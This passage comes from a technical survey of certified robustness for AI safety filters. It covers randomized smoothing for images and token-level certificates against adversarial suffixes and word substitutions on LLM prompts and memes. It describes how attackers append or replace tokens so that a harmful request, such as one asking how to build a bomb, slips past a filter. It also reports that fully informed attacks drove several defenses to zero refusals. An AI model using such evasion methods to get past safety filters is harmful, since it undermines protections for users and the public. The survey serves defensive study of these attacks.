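A filter need not use a majority. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, let a safety filter block when the share of flagged copies exceeds a small threshold $\tau$. The same inequality then gives a radius of

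$$\sigma\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big).$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the guaranteed share falls with distance like this:

| Size of the attacker's change | Share of copies the filter still blocks, at least | Majority vote | Threshold of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | blocks | blocks |
| 0.5 | 91% | blocks | blocks |
| 1.0 | 63% | blocks | blocks |
| 1.5 | 25% | no guarantee | blocks |
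| 2.0 | 4.7% | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% raises the radius from 1.16 to 1.99. As usual, reducing misses increases false alarms, because the filter now also blocks any harmless image of which $f$ flags more than 5% of the copies. If $f$ flags 1% of a harmless image's copies, no change smaller than 1.16 gets the image blocked under a majority vote, but under the 5% threshold that radius falls to 0.34.

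Cohen and colleagues proved that $p_A$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the half-space classifier has exactly this $p_A$ and changes its decision just beyond the radius. If $f$ is linear, a majority vote over noisy copies of the input makes the same decisions as $f$, and the certified radius is the true distance to the boundary. Adding Gaussian noise to a linear probe's input activations would therefore not make the probe harder to fool.

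The toy filter is at the other extreme. For a request in the middle of its gap, with $\sigma = 0.05$, the certified radius is 0.12, although the vote never fails anywhere on the line. Neural networks seem to fall in between. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed image classifier and changed its decision for 17% of the images with perturbations of up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53% with perturbations of up to twice the radius. A stronger attack might have succeeded more often.

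A developer who knows more about $f$ can certify a larger radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a radius that accounts for how quickly the base classifier's output can change, which rules out the sudden jump at the half-space's boundary. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses certificates that also use the classifier's responses to other noise distributions. The filter still votes with the original noise, and the extra distributions only narrow down what $f$ could be.

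### The ceiling set by the number of copies

Suppose $f$ blocks every possible input, so that the true radius is infinite. After $n$ blocked copies out of $n$, the lower bound is still only $\alpha^{1/n}$, and the largest radius the procedure can return is

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n}).$$

For 10,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound is 99.931%, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the ceiling is about 1.60. More copies help very slowly:

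| Noisy copies $n$ | Lower bound if all agree | Largest possible radius, $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 |

With small samples, certified accuracy can greatly understate a filter's robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 copies and found certified accuracy up to 30 percentage points below the robustness observed under attack. The paper attributes the gap to the Clopper–Pearson bound. Part of the gap may instead arise because the attacks were built against a different model and then transferred, and such attacks tend to be weaker than ones aimed at the filter itself.

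### What researchers have certified for images

The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 in 2019, when no other kind of certified defence worked on ImageNet. They improved on earlier smoothing methods mainly by deriving the exact radius, where earlier proofs gave smaller radii for the same classifier.

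They also trained the classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images does badly on noisy ones. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, found that whether this training helps depends on the distribution of the data.

Denoisers brought the next large gain. The certificate holds for any function $f$, so $f$ can denoise each noisy copy before classifying it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a public classifier with a public diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise. Without training anything, they certified 71% at radius 0.5, 14 points above the best earlier result. They ran the denoiser once per copy. Running it in many small steps, as people do to generate pictures, made the classifier less accurate, perhaps because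 each step adds a little new noise and destroys information about the original.

A denoiser also makes mistakes, and its output can differ from the photographs the classifier learned from. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues searched for noise that caused especially harmful errors and trained the classifier on the resulting denoised images (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). At radius 0.5, their classifier scored 62% without extra training, 68% after training on ordinary denoised images, and 74% after training on the images made with the harmful noise.

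| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13% | 29% |

The last column comes from only 100 images, so each figure has a sampling error of about nine points either way. The lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 could therefore be due to chance, but the lead at radius 3.0 is too large for that. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to do the work of both denoiser and classifier. They report that its certified accuracy is on average 5.3 points higher than that of Carlini and colleagues' method, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

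Some newer figures are much higher but need more caution. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives 81% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, at a radius of 3.0 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. The best earlier method in its comparison had 29%. The new method replaces the many noisy copies with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network, so its radius is only as reliable as that approximation. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues needs no such approximation.

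The average certified radius, a popular summary figure, is also misleading. *Average Certified Radius Is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* proves that a trivial classifier can make it arbitrarily large. For example, a filter that blocks everything has an infinite true radius on every harmful input. The paper also found that existing training methods raised the average while making classifiers less robust on hard inputs. This would be bad for a filter, because an attacker can start from a hard input.

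### Lost accuracy and many model calls

A larger radius needs more noise, and more noise makes the copies harder to recognise. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smoothed version's accuracy on clean photographs was 69.6% at $\sigma = 1.0$, 55.2% at $\sigma = 1.5$ and 46.8% at $\sigma = 2.0$. The paper's method guides the denoiser towards the original image while accounting for the information this reveals. Its best variant raised the three figures to 70%, 60% and 48%, so most of the loss remained.

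The ceiling makes this loss of accuracy hard to avoid. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 copies, so at $\sigma = 0.5$ they could not certify any radius above 1.6. Their results at radius 2.0 and above required the classifier with $\sigma = 1.0$, whose accuracy on clean images was 68%, compared with 79% at $\sigma = 0.5$. A developer who deploys a single noise level must choose between these two classifiers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) partly solves this problem by letting the noise level depend on the input. It proves that the certificate remains valid if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region.

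These losses would probably be smaller for a filter with two categories than they are on ImageNet, which has a thousand. But some developers calibrate their filters to refuse one ordinary conversation in a thousand, and by that standard even a loss of one percentage point would be large.

Randomized smoothing takes computation both before and after deployment. Before deployment, a developer computes certificates on test inputs. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image for 100,000 copies, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 images this way at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Denoising in several steps can take far longer. Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes for one image with 10,000 copies. After deployment, the filter only has to vote, which takes fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues got a decision in 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. But each request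 still requires 100 runs of the filter, so a filter that needs 1% as much computation per run as the model it guards would use as much in total as the model.

Votes over fewer noisy copies are also more often inconclusive. The smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, on 4% with 1,000 and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention more likely by moving an input to where the vote is nearly tied, so a filter has to block any input on which it abstains, and this will block some harmless inputs too.

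A developer can account for the chance of error in a small vote by certifying more than a bare majority. In the running example, the true share stays above 75% for any change smaller than $0.5 \times (2.326 - 0.674)$, or 0.83. A majority vote over 100 copies then goes wrong with probability below four in a million. The radius of 0.83 therefore covers the filter's actual vote, whereas the radius of 1.16 assumes infinitely many copies.

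*RRISE* tries to remove the repeated runs by training a second network to predict the share. It then uses a calibration set to turn the predictions into radii that are correct with high probability. This kind of calibration assumes new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so the guarantee is again only average-case.

### Why the choice of norm matters in high dimensions

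The formula $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ does not contain $d$, the number of values in the image, but how much an attacker may change each value within a given ℓ2 radius depends on $d$. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If an attacker may change each of them by up to $\epsilon$, which is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm, the total change can have an ℓ2 norm of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, or $388\,\epsilon$. A certified ℓ2 radius of 1.16 therefore guarantees protection only up to $\epsilon = 0.003$, which is less than one brightness level out of 255.

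Another noise distribution doesn't solve this. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Take a classifier that looks only at the average of all the coordinates. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of just $s/\sqrt{d}$, while an attacker who adds $\epsilon$ to every coordinate moves the average by the full $\epsilon$. Chebyshev-type inequalities then show that for any such noise there is a classifier with $p_A \ge 0.99$ whose majority decision the attacker can change as soon as

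$$\epsilon > \frac{11\,s}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

A certificate based only on $p_A$ must account for this classifier, so it cannot certify an $\epsilon$ above that value. For the ImageNet image and $s = 0.5$, the limit is 0.014, or 3.6 brightness levels. To certify a fixed $\epsilon$, a defender would have to increase the noise in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, which soon destroys the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several negative results from 2020 that suggest an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

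For the ℓp norms between these two, with $p > 2$, converting the ℓ2 certificate divides the radius by $d^{1/2 - 1/p}$. The ℓ1 norm is never smaller than the ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ2 certificate also holds for ℓ1 with the same radius.

Even for the ℓ2 norm, the certificate covers about the same amount of visible change at higher resolution. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. If an image has 16 pixels in place of each original pixel, averaging them cuts the noise by a factor of four, so the defender can use four times the $\sigma$ and certify four times the radius. But the same visible change, spread over 16 times as many pixels, also has four times the ℓ2 norm.

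### The same average in smoothed analysis

Smoothed analysis and randomized smoothing both use $g(x)$, the probability that $f$ blocks a noisy copy of $x$. A smoothed guarantee requires $g(x) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$ for every harmful $x$ in $K$, so each attempt can still get through with probability up to $\varepsilon$. Randomized smoothing makes a yes-or-no decision, blocking $x$ when $g(x) > \tau$. Its certificate is a worst-case guarantee that $g(x') > \tau$ for every $x'$ within the radius of $x$.

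In the running example, at least 91% of the noisy copies lead to a block for any change of size 0.5. If the noise came from the world and $f$ received only one copy, this would be a smoothed guarantee with a miss rate of up to 9% that holds only near $x$. A majority vote over many copies reduces the miss rate at that distance almost to zero.

Because the defender generates the noise, $\sigma$ has a definite meaning, which answers Bach and colleagues' complaint that nobody can say what the noise in smoothed analysis stands for. Adding the noise also has a drawback, because a larger $\sigma$ changes which inputs the filter blocks. In smoothed analysis, a larger $\sigma$ improves the bound on the simplex method's running time without changing the algorithm.

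The noise also differs in size. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise added to an ImageNet image has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, which is the norm of a uniformly mid-grey picture and about 170 times the certified radius of 1.16. The noise is spread over 150,528 directions, so its standard deviation in the one direction the attacker chooses is only 0.5.

The two guarantees differ most in which inputs they cover. A smoothed guarantee holds wherever in $K$ the attacker starts, while a certificate holds only near one tested input. The certificate also shows that the filter's decision is stable, but not that it is right. If the filter allows an image with a radius of 1.16, it would also have allowed every input within that radius, but the image may still be harmful. Developers therefore compute certificates for inputs whose correct label they know and report the share that pass.

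This certified accuracy considers the worst case over small changes to an image but averages over the starting images, a combination that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. If certified accuracy is 74%, the other 26% of test images have no correct decision certified at that radius. An attacker may start from one of those images or from an image unlike any in the test set.

### A framework that contains both

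Both approaches are special cases of a single expression. Let $q$ be any measure of how well a classifier does on an input, and consider

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le r} \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,q(x + \delta + z)\,\big].$$

This is a worst-case analysis when there is no noise, and an average over noise around a fixed input when $r = 0$. If $q$ is 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise, it is the quantity that randomized smoothing bounds. *Smoothed Robustness Analysis* (Crespo and Teramae, 2024) develops a framework of this kind, modelled on the smoothed analysis of algorithms. Its special cases include worst-case analysis, average-case analysis and randomized smoothing.

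They used it to address randomized smoothing's need for enormous samples when the noise is small. To certify a radius of 1.0 at $\alpha = 0.001$, even if every copy agrees, a developer needs about 300 copies at $\sigma = 0.5$, 220,000 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and $9 \times 10^{23}$ at $\sigma = 0.1$. Crespo writes in *Trustworthy machine learning* that small noise makes certification impractical, while large noise makes the classifier less accurate. A way to certify with small noise would suit safety filters, which have to preserve fine distinctions.

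Crespo and Teramae replace the yes-or-no measure with the margin, the amount by which the network's output for the correct label exceeds its largest output for a wrong one. They also constrain the network so that its outputs cannot change faster than a known rate, called a Lipschitz constant.

A filter with one score is the simplest illustration. Suppose the score changes by at most $L$ times the size of any change to the input. The average score over noisy copies, $\bar{s}(x)$, then obeys the same limit, so if the filter blocks when $\bar{s}$ exceeds $\tau$, no change smaller than

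$$\frac{\bar{s}(x) - \tau}{L}$$

gets a blocked input through. With $\bar{s} = 0.9$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $L = 0.4$, the radius is 1.0. The noise level does not appear in the formula, and sampling is much less of a problem. For scores between 0 and 1, 10,000 copies are enough to bound the average to within 0.02 at $\alpha = 0.001$, whatever $\sigma$ is.

Crespo and Teramae trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They trained networks to maximise three quantities: the margin without noise, the expected margin under noise, and the certified radius from randomized smoothing. They found their approach improved robustness to both attacks and random noise, and they say it certifies more confidently than randomized smoothing because it works with small noise.

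The claim about small noise is correct, but the advantage comes mainly from knowing the Lipschitz constant. As $\sigma$ goes to 0, $\bar{s}(x)$ becomes the ordinary score, and the formula gives a certificate that needs no noise. Randomized smoothing gives its radius without assuming anything about the network, which matters because nobody has a useful value of $L$ for most large networks. Cohen and colleagues note that known bounds on $L$ tend to be very loose for expressive networks. With $L = 1{,}000$, the radius in the example would be 0.0004.

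Crespo and Teramae avoided the problem in their experiments by building $L$ into the network. They trained it with closed-form estimates that are valid for orthogonal layers, which preserve distances. Crespo's thesis says that the extra computation makes these layers impractical for larger networks, and it proposes a more practical way to maximise the expected margin. The published results on digits and small images are evidence that the expected margin is a good training target for networks of the size tested. Safety filters built from language models are far larger, and their developers would first need a way to obtain a small, provable $L$.

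## Certificates for prompts and for text with images

Adding a little Gaussian noise to an image makes it slightly grainier, but nothing similar works for text. A language model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered by its place in a fixed vocabulary. Adding 1 to a token's number usually produces a token with an unrelated meaning. A developer could add noise to the vectors that the model computes from the tokens, but an ℓ2 radius for those vectors is hard to translate into a number of changed words.

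Researchers therefore alter whole tokens. They delete some, as in *AdaptDel* (2025), hide some behind a mask symbol, or replace some with random tokens. The size of an attack is then the number of tokens the attacker adds or replaces.

### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

The simplest certificate for prompts uses no randomness. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who appends up to $m$ tokens to a harmful request so that a filter misses it. Their method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt as received, then without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $m$. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these $m + 1$ versions.

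In one of their examples, the attacker adds six nonsense tokens to a request for instructions to make a bomb. After erase-and-check has removed six tokens, what remains is exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the attack fails, whatever the six tokens were. For a harmful prompt $P$ and any suffix $a$ of at most $m$ tokens,

$$\Pr[\text{erase-and-check blocks } P + a] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{the filter blocks } P].$$

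A developer can therefore compute the certified accuracy without running any attacks, by measuring how often the filter flags unaltered harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured this on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Llama 2, a general language model that they instructed to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests. These rates of 92% and 100% are the certified accuracies for every $m$.

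Like certified accuracy for images, these figures are averages over the starting points. The certificate doesn't cover the 8% of requests that Llama 2 misses, or requests that an attacker rewords until the filter misses them.

Erase-and-check blocks a prompt if the filter flags any one version, which makes it much stronger than a majority vote over the same versions. Kumar and colleagues proved that a majority vote cannot certify a suffix longer than $m/2$, because each added token adds another version to the vote, and in the worst case the filter allows all the new ones. They could drop the majority requirement because attackers have little reason to make harmless requests look harmful.

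### More places to hide, more versions to check

If the attacker may insert one block of tokens anywhere in the prompt, erase-and-check has to try erasing every possible block. If the attacker may scatter the tokens, it has to try every subset. For a prompt that is 50 tokens long when it arrives, the number of versions grows like this:

| Where the added tokens may be | Most tokens added | Versions to check |
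|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 811 |
| Scattered | 6 | 18 million |
| Scattered | 20 | about $10^{14}$ |

With DistilBERT, checking a harmless prompt against up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds on average, compared with 0.01 seconds for the filter alone, even though the prompts averaged 14 tokens.

Every extra version also gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm. If the filter had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version, erase-and-check would reject 2% of harmless prompts with 21 versions and 56% with 811. Real errors on versions of the same prompt tend to occur together, so the increase is smaller. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check allowed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. In the block setting, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster, while DistilBERT still allowed 98.3% with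 blocks of up to 30 tokens. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless prompts, which probably helped.

These harmless prompts were easy. ChatGPT wrote them, and a typical one asks for a description of Marie Curie's life. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" is harder, because erasing the last word leaves a harmful request. A better filter can't fix this, because the guarantee requires erase-and-check to block any flagged request followed by a few more tokens, even if those tokens make the request harmless.

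Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught more than 90% of the suffixes that an automated search had found, in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. The filter alone missed every attack with 20 added tokens. But the random sample includes the original request only 30% of the time, so the guaranteed chance of blocking each attempt is 30%. Any higher rate depends on the filter recognising other versions, such as those with a few attack tokens left.

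### What a fully informed attacker can do

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested defences without a certificate against an attacker who knows everything about them. They attacked three small open models with an automated search for a 20-token suffix, using 50 harmful prompts. The defences included a filter for statistically unusual text and three that added examples of refusals, reminders or specially optimised text to the prompt.

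When the search used only the undefended model, the defended models refused between 70% and 100% of the prompts. When it ran against the complete defended system, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and defence refused none, and the other refused 2%. Chen and colleagues counted refusals by looking for set phrases, so the figures don't measure how harmful the other answers were. Few real attackers have this much access, but the results show that a defence's success against less informed attacks is weak evidence of worst-case robustness.

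The same search did much worse against defences that alter the prompt at random, which still refused between 62% and 88% of the prompts. Chen and colleagues don't trust these figures, because twenty tokens are enough to add an instruction to refuse the request and explain its dangers, and a filter might reasonably allow the result. So a filter's true worst-case robustness to such suffixes should be low, and the randomness probably just made the successful suffixes harder to find. A certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how good the search was.

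### The knapsack certificate

Chen and colleagues certify a smoothed filter, which checks many noisy copies of a prompt and blocks the prompt if the share of flagged copies exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Each token in each copy changes independently with probability $\beta$, to a mask symbol under masking noise or to a random other token under replacement noise.

As with images, the certificate must hold for the worst filter consistent with the measured share $p_A$ of flagged copies. The Neyman–Pearson lemma again identifies this filter by comparing how likely each noisy copy is under the altered prompt and under the original.

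Suppose $\beta = 0.25$, the filter flags 95% of the noisy copies of a request about a bomb, and the attacker replaces the word "bomb" with "cake". The word "bomb" is visible in 75% of the original prompt's copies. The altered prompt can't produce these copies, so their likelihood ratio is 0. In the other 25%, a mask hides the word. These copies are equally likely under both prompts, so their ratio is 1. In the worst case, the flagged 95% includes every copy where "bomb" is visible, and the remaining 20% must be masked copies. The filter therefore still flags at least 20% of the altered prompt's copies.

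If the attacker replaces $m$ tokens, a copy is useful to the defender only if masks hide all $m$ positions, which happens with probability $\beta^m$. The guaranteed share is then

$$\max\{0,\; p_A - (1 - \beta^m)\}.$$

| Tokens replaced | $p_A$ = 95% | $p_A$ = 99% | $p_A$ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 5.25% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.56% | 1.56% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.39% |

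The calculation resembles a knapsack problem. Each group of copies has one probability under the original prompt and another under the altered prompt. The worst filter selects copies whose total probability is $p_A$ under the original prompt and as small as possible under the altered one. With Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two probabilities varies continuously, so a flat boundary separates the selected copies from the rest. With text, many copies have the same ratio, so the worst filter may have to select only part of a group, as it did with the masked copies above.

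Replacement noise gives more than two ratios. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, random replacement can produce a copy that shows "bomb" from the altered prompt, but the ratio for that copy is only about 1 in 150,000. Chen and colleagues proved that, for the same $\beta$ and $p_A$, replacement noise never gives a smaller certified budget than masking, unless $\beta$ is almost 1. With a vocabulary this large, the two budgets are nearly identical.

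The last column of the table shows the main difficulty with text. Even if the filter flags every masked copy, replacing one token can reduce the guaranteed share to 25%, so a majority vote cannot certify a single replaced token at this noise level. Raising $\beta$ above 50% would in principle make this possible, but the filter would then have to judge prompts with more than half their words missing. Chen and colleagues instead lowered the threshold to $\tau = 4.6 \times 10^{-5}$.

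### Certified token budgets

To measure the budgets, Chen and colleagues made a million noisy copies of each of 50 AdvBench prompts and used a second model to try to repair each copy before passing it to the filter. For attacks that may replace any token, they used $\beta = 0.1$. With replacement noise, the average certified budget was 2.02 tokens with GPT-4o as the filter, 1.54 with Llama-3-8B and 1.02 with Vicuna-7B. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

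A certified budget of two tokens may be close to the most that anyone should want for prompts this short. Chen and colleagues estimated the fewest tokens one would have to change in each prompt to remove its harmful meaning. One less than that is the largest number of changes that always leaves the request harmful, and it averaged 2.12. A filter with a larger certified budget is certain to block some prompts that are no longer harmful. This seems to have happened when GPT-4o repaired the masked copies for the Llama-3-8B filter, where the average budget was 2.76. GPT-4o could apparently guess the original harmful request from context even after someone had removed the harmful words.

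Repairing the copies could also make a filter more likely to allow them. In one example, a repair model changed "hack into" a corporate network to "log into".

Longer prompts don't solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, their estimate of the semantic limit rose to 14.6 tokens, while the certified budget for replacement noise at $\beta = 0.25$ rose only to 6.62. The noise replaces important and unimportant words equally often, so it sometimes hides the harmful meaning by itself.

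They also certified a setting that resembles suffix attacks, with an average budget of 6.41 tokens for Llama-3-8B under replacement noise. The defender adds padding to the end of the prompt, leaves the first ten tokens unchanged, and applies noise with $\beta = 0.25$ to everything after them, since the defender cannot know where an attacker's suffix begins. The budget counts replaced tokens in this noisy region, so it doesn't mean that the filter withstands every six-token suffix.

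At $\beta = 1$, the certified budget in this setting is infinite because the noise destroys everything after the tenth token. The filter judges every prompt by its first ten tokens, so the attacker's text has no effect. Chen and colleagues warn against treating such budgets as a measure of safety, because a few added words can make a harmful request harmless.

### Memes that are harmful only in combination

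Many models now accept images together with text, and an attacker can change both. Delattre and colleagues certified LLaVA-Guard, a filter that reads a text, an image and a written policy, against such attacks. Their method, hybrid randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to the image and replacement noise to the text in every copy of the input.

They tested it on cases where neither the text nor the picture is harmful alone. They started with Hateful Memes, a public dataset, and dropped every item whose text LLaVA-Guard flagged. They then used an image editor to remove the writing from the pictures and kept only pictures that LLaVA-Guard classified as safe. Of these, they kept the 400 items that it flagged when it was given the picture and text together. One has the text "Look how many people love you", which is offensive only with its picture.

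Separate certificates for the text and the image cannot be combined into a guarantee against an attacker who changes both. As Delattre and colleagues point out, each certificate assumes that the other input stays fixed, so it no longer applies once the attacker changes that input.

The earlier examples show how testing image and text changes separately can miss an attack that combines them. Suppose a filter flags 99% of noisy copies, with $\sigma = 0.5$ for the image, masking at $\beta = 0.25$ for the text, and a threshold of 20%. An image change of size 1.0 leaves at least 63% of the copies flagged, and replacing one word leaves at least 24%, so the filter passes both tests. If the attacker makes both changes, only the 25% of copies with the word masked are unaffected by the text change. In the worst case, all the copies the filter originally missed are in this group, so it had flagged 96%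 of the group, and the image change can reduce this to 40%. Only 10% of all copies (40% of 25%) then remain flagged, which is below the threshold.

Hybrid smoothing does this calculation exactly. The likelihood ratio of a noisy copy is the text ratio multiplied by the image ratio:

$$\gamma(z_{\text{text}}, z_{\text{image}}) = \gamma_{\text{text}}(z_{\text{text}}) \cdot \gamma_{\text{image}}(z_{\text{image}}).$$

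The image ratio varies continuously, so it breaks the ties that the text ratios create. The worst filter then flags exactly the copies whose ratio lies below a single cut-off, which bisection can find very quickly.

| Method | Average image radius | Average suffix budget |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 tokens |
| Hybrid | 3.76 | 3.07 tokens |

The joint certificate is only slightly weaker than the separate ones. However, its image radius of 3.76 applies when the attacker adds one token, so it doesn't guarantee that the filter withstands an image change of that size together with three added tokens.

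Delattre and colleagues also averaged over a favourable subset, the 100 items for which text-only or hybrid smoothing could certify at least one token. If the other 300 items have a text budget of zero, as this selection implies, the hybrid average over all 400 is about 0.8 tokens. On MM-SafetyBench, a broader set of 1,680 items, only 7.5% were harmful solely when text and image were combined. Those items averaged 3.62 tokens and a radius of 3.37.

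Certified accuracy falls quickly as the suffix grows. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it was 38% for three added tokens and an image change of 0.5. For five or more added tokens, the certificate guaranteed almost nothing, even with almost no change to the image.

When the attacker may replace any token, the average hybrid budget drops to 0.33 tokens, so the method can't certify even one replacement for most items. Text noise alone gave an average of 1.02 tokens. A meme's text is short, and replacing "love" with "hate" can change its whole meaning. The noise also lowers accuracy more here because it alters the original text. At $\beta = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothed filter's accuracy on these harmful items was 34%, compared with 94% when the noise affected only the suffix.

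Certifying one item with 10,000 noisy copies took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics processor, because the method repeats its work for several suffix lengths. Image-only smoothing took 156 seconds. A faster variant took 44 seconds but reduced the average radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average suffix budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens.

### A threshold of one copy in 22,000

Both sets of certificates depend on the threshold $\tau = 4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, which means the smoothed filter treats an input as unsafe if the base filter flags more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies. Delattre and colleagues call this conservative, and the filter does block on very slight evidence, but a lower threshold also makes a certificate easier to obtain. For an image with $\sigma = 1.0$, a filter that flags half of the noisy copies has a certified radius of 0 under a majority vote and 3.91 with this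 threshold. If it flags a tenth of them, the radius with this threshold is 2.63.

Delattre and colleagues also attacked the smoothed filter directly by searching for harmful changes to text and image together. The attacks never broke the certificate. The paper's discussion treats the reported figures as shares of noisy copies. On that reading, attacks within the certified budgets raised the share of copies judged safe to about 74%, and to 90% with four extra tokens, so they would have succeeded against a majority vote.

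Harmless prompts are the harder case. Chen and colleagues' filters flagged about 95% of the noisy copies of harmful prompts, but they must flag fewer than 0.0046% of the copies of a harmless prompt for the smoothed filter to let it through. If a filter flags one in a thousand copies of a student's chemistry question, that is 22 times the threshold, so the smoothed filter blocks the question. The noise can itself turn a harmless request into a harmful one. Suppose masking one particular word lets the repair model fill in something harmful. At $\beta = 0.25$, a mask hides that word in a quarter of the copies, so the repair model can make this mistake at most about once in 5,400 tries if the request is to get through.

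A developer who wants to block at most 0.1% of harmless inputs could try to ensure this by limiting the average share of noisy copies that are flagged. If that average over harmless inputs is $a$, then at most a fraction $a/\tau$ of those inputs can exceed the threshold $\tau$. Guaranteeing 0.1% this way would require $a$ to be below one in 22 million. A higher average might also be acceptable, because the flagged copies could all belong to a few inputs, but showing this would require testing many noisy copies of many harmless inputs.

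The certificates also describe the true share of flagged copies, which a live filter has to estimate. Suppose an attack reduces that share to just above $\tau$, and the filter blocks an input as soon as the base filter flags one copy. With $n$ copies, the attack gets through with probability $(1 - \tau)^n$. For $n = 100$ that is 99.5%, and for $n = 10{,}000$ it is still 63%. Catching the attack 99% of the time takes about 100,000 copies. A higher threshold would need far fewer, but Chen and colleagues' budgets for replacing any token, shown here for masking noise, shrink as the threshold rises:

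| Threshold $\tau$ | Average certified tokens | Copies needed to catch 99% of attacks at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 1.64 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.39 | 46,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.15 | 4,600 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 459 |
| 10% | 0 | 44 |

One H100 would take more than seven minutes to process 100,000 copies at the speed of Delattre and colleagues' fastest variant. The filter can stop at the first flag, so most openly harmful requests would need only a copy or two, but harmless requests, which make up nearly all traffic, would need all 100,000. The rule also makes false alarms more likely. The base filter would have to flag fewer than one in 100 million of a harmless request's noisy copies to keep the chance of blocking that request below 0.1%.

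None of the three papers shows that a certified filter can meet the false-alarm rates developers want. Kumar and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 2% to 3% on their easy prompts, while Cunningham and colleagues aimed for 0.1% on real conversations. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold $\tau$ using harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot questions. They made 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt. If a filter flags none of them, the true share of noisy copies it would flag is below $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ with 99% confidence. They note that they chose the threshold on these same prompts, so the result doesn't establish a false-alarm rate for other harmless inputs. Delattre and colleagues used the same threshold for a different filter and for inputs with images. They checked that image noise alone did not cause LLaVA-Guard to flag their items, but they report no false-alarm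 rate for harmless memes.

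## Guarantees against most perturbations instead of all

A certificate that holds for every change within a budget fails if even one change in the budget alters the decision, which is why the certified budgets for prompts came to only a few words. A developer can ask for less and require only that most changes leave the decision correct. This is probabilistic robustness. It needs a distribution of perturbations $\delta$ and a tolerance $\rho$, and a filter $f$ has it at an input $x$ with correct label $y$ if

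$$\Pr_{\delta}[\,f(x+\delta) \ne y\,] \le \rho.$$

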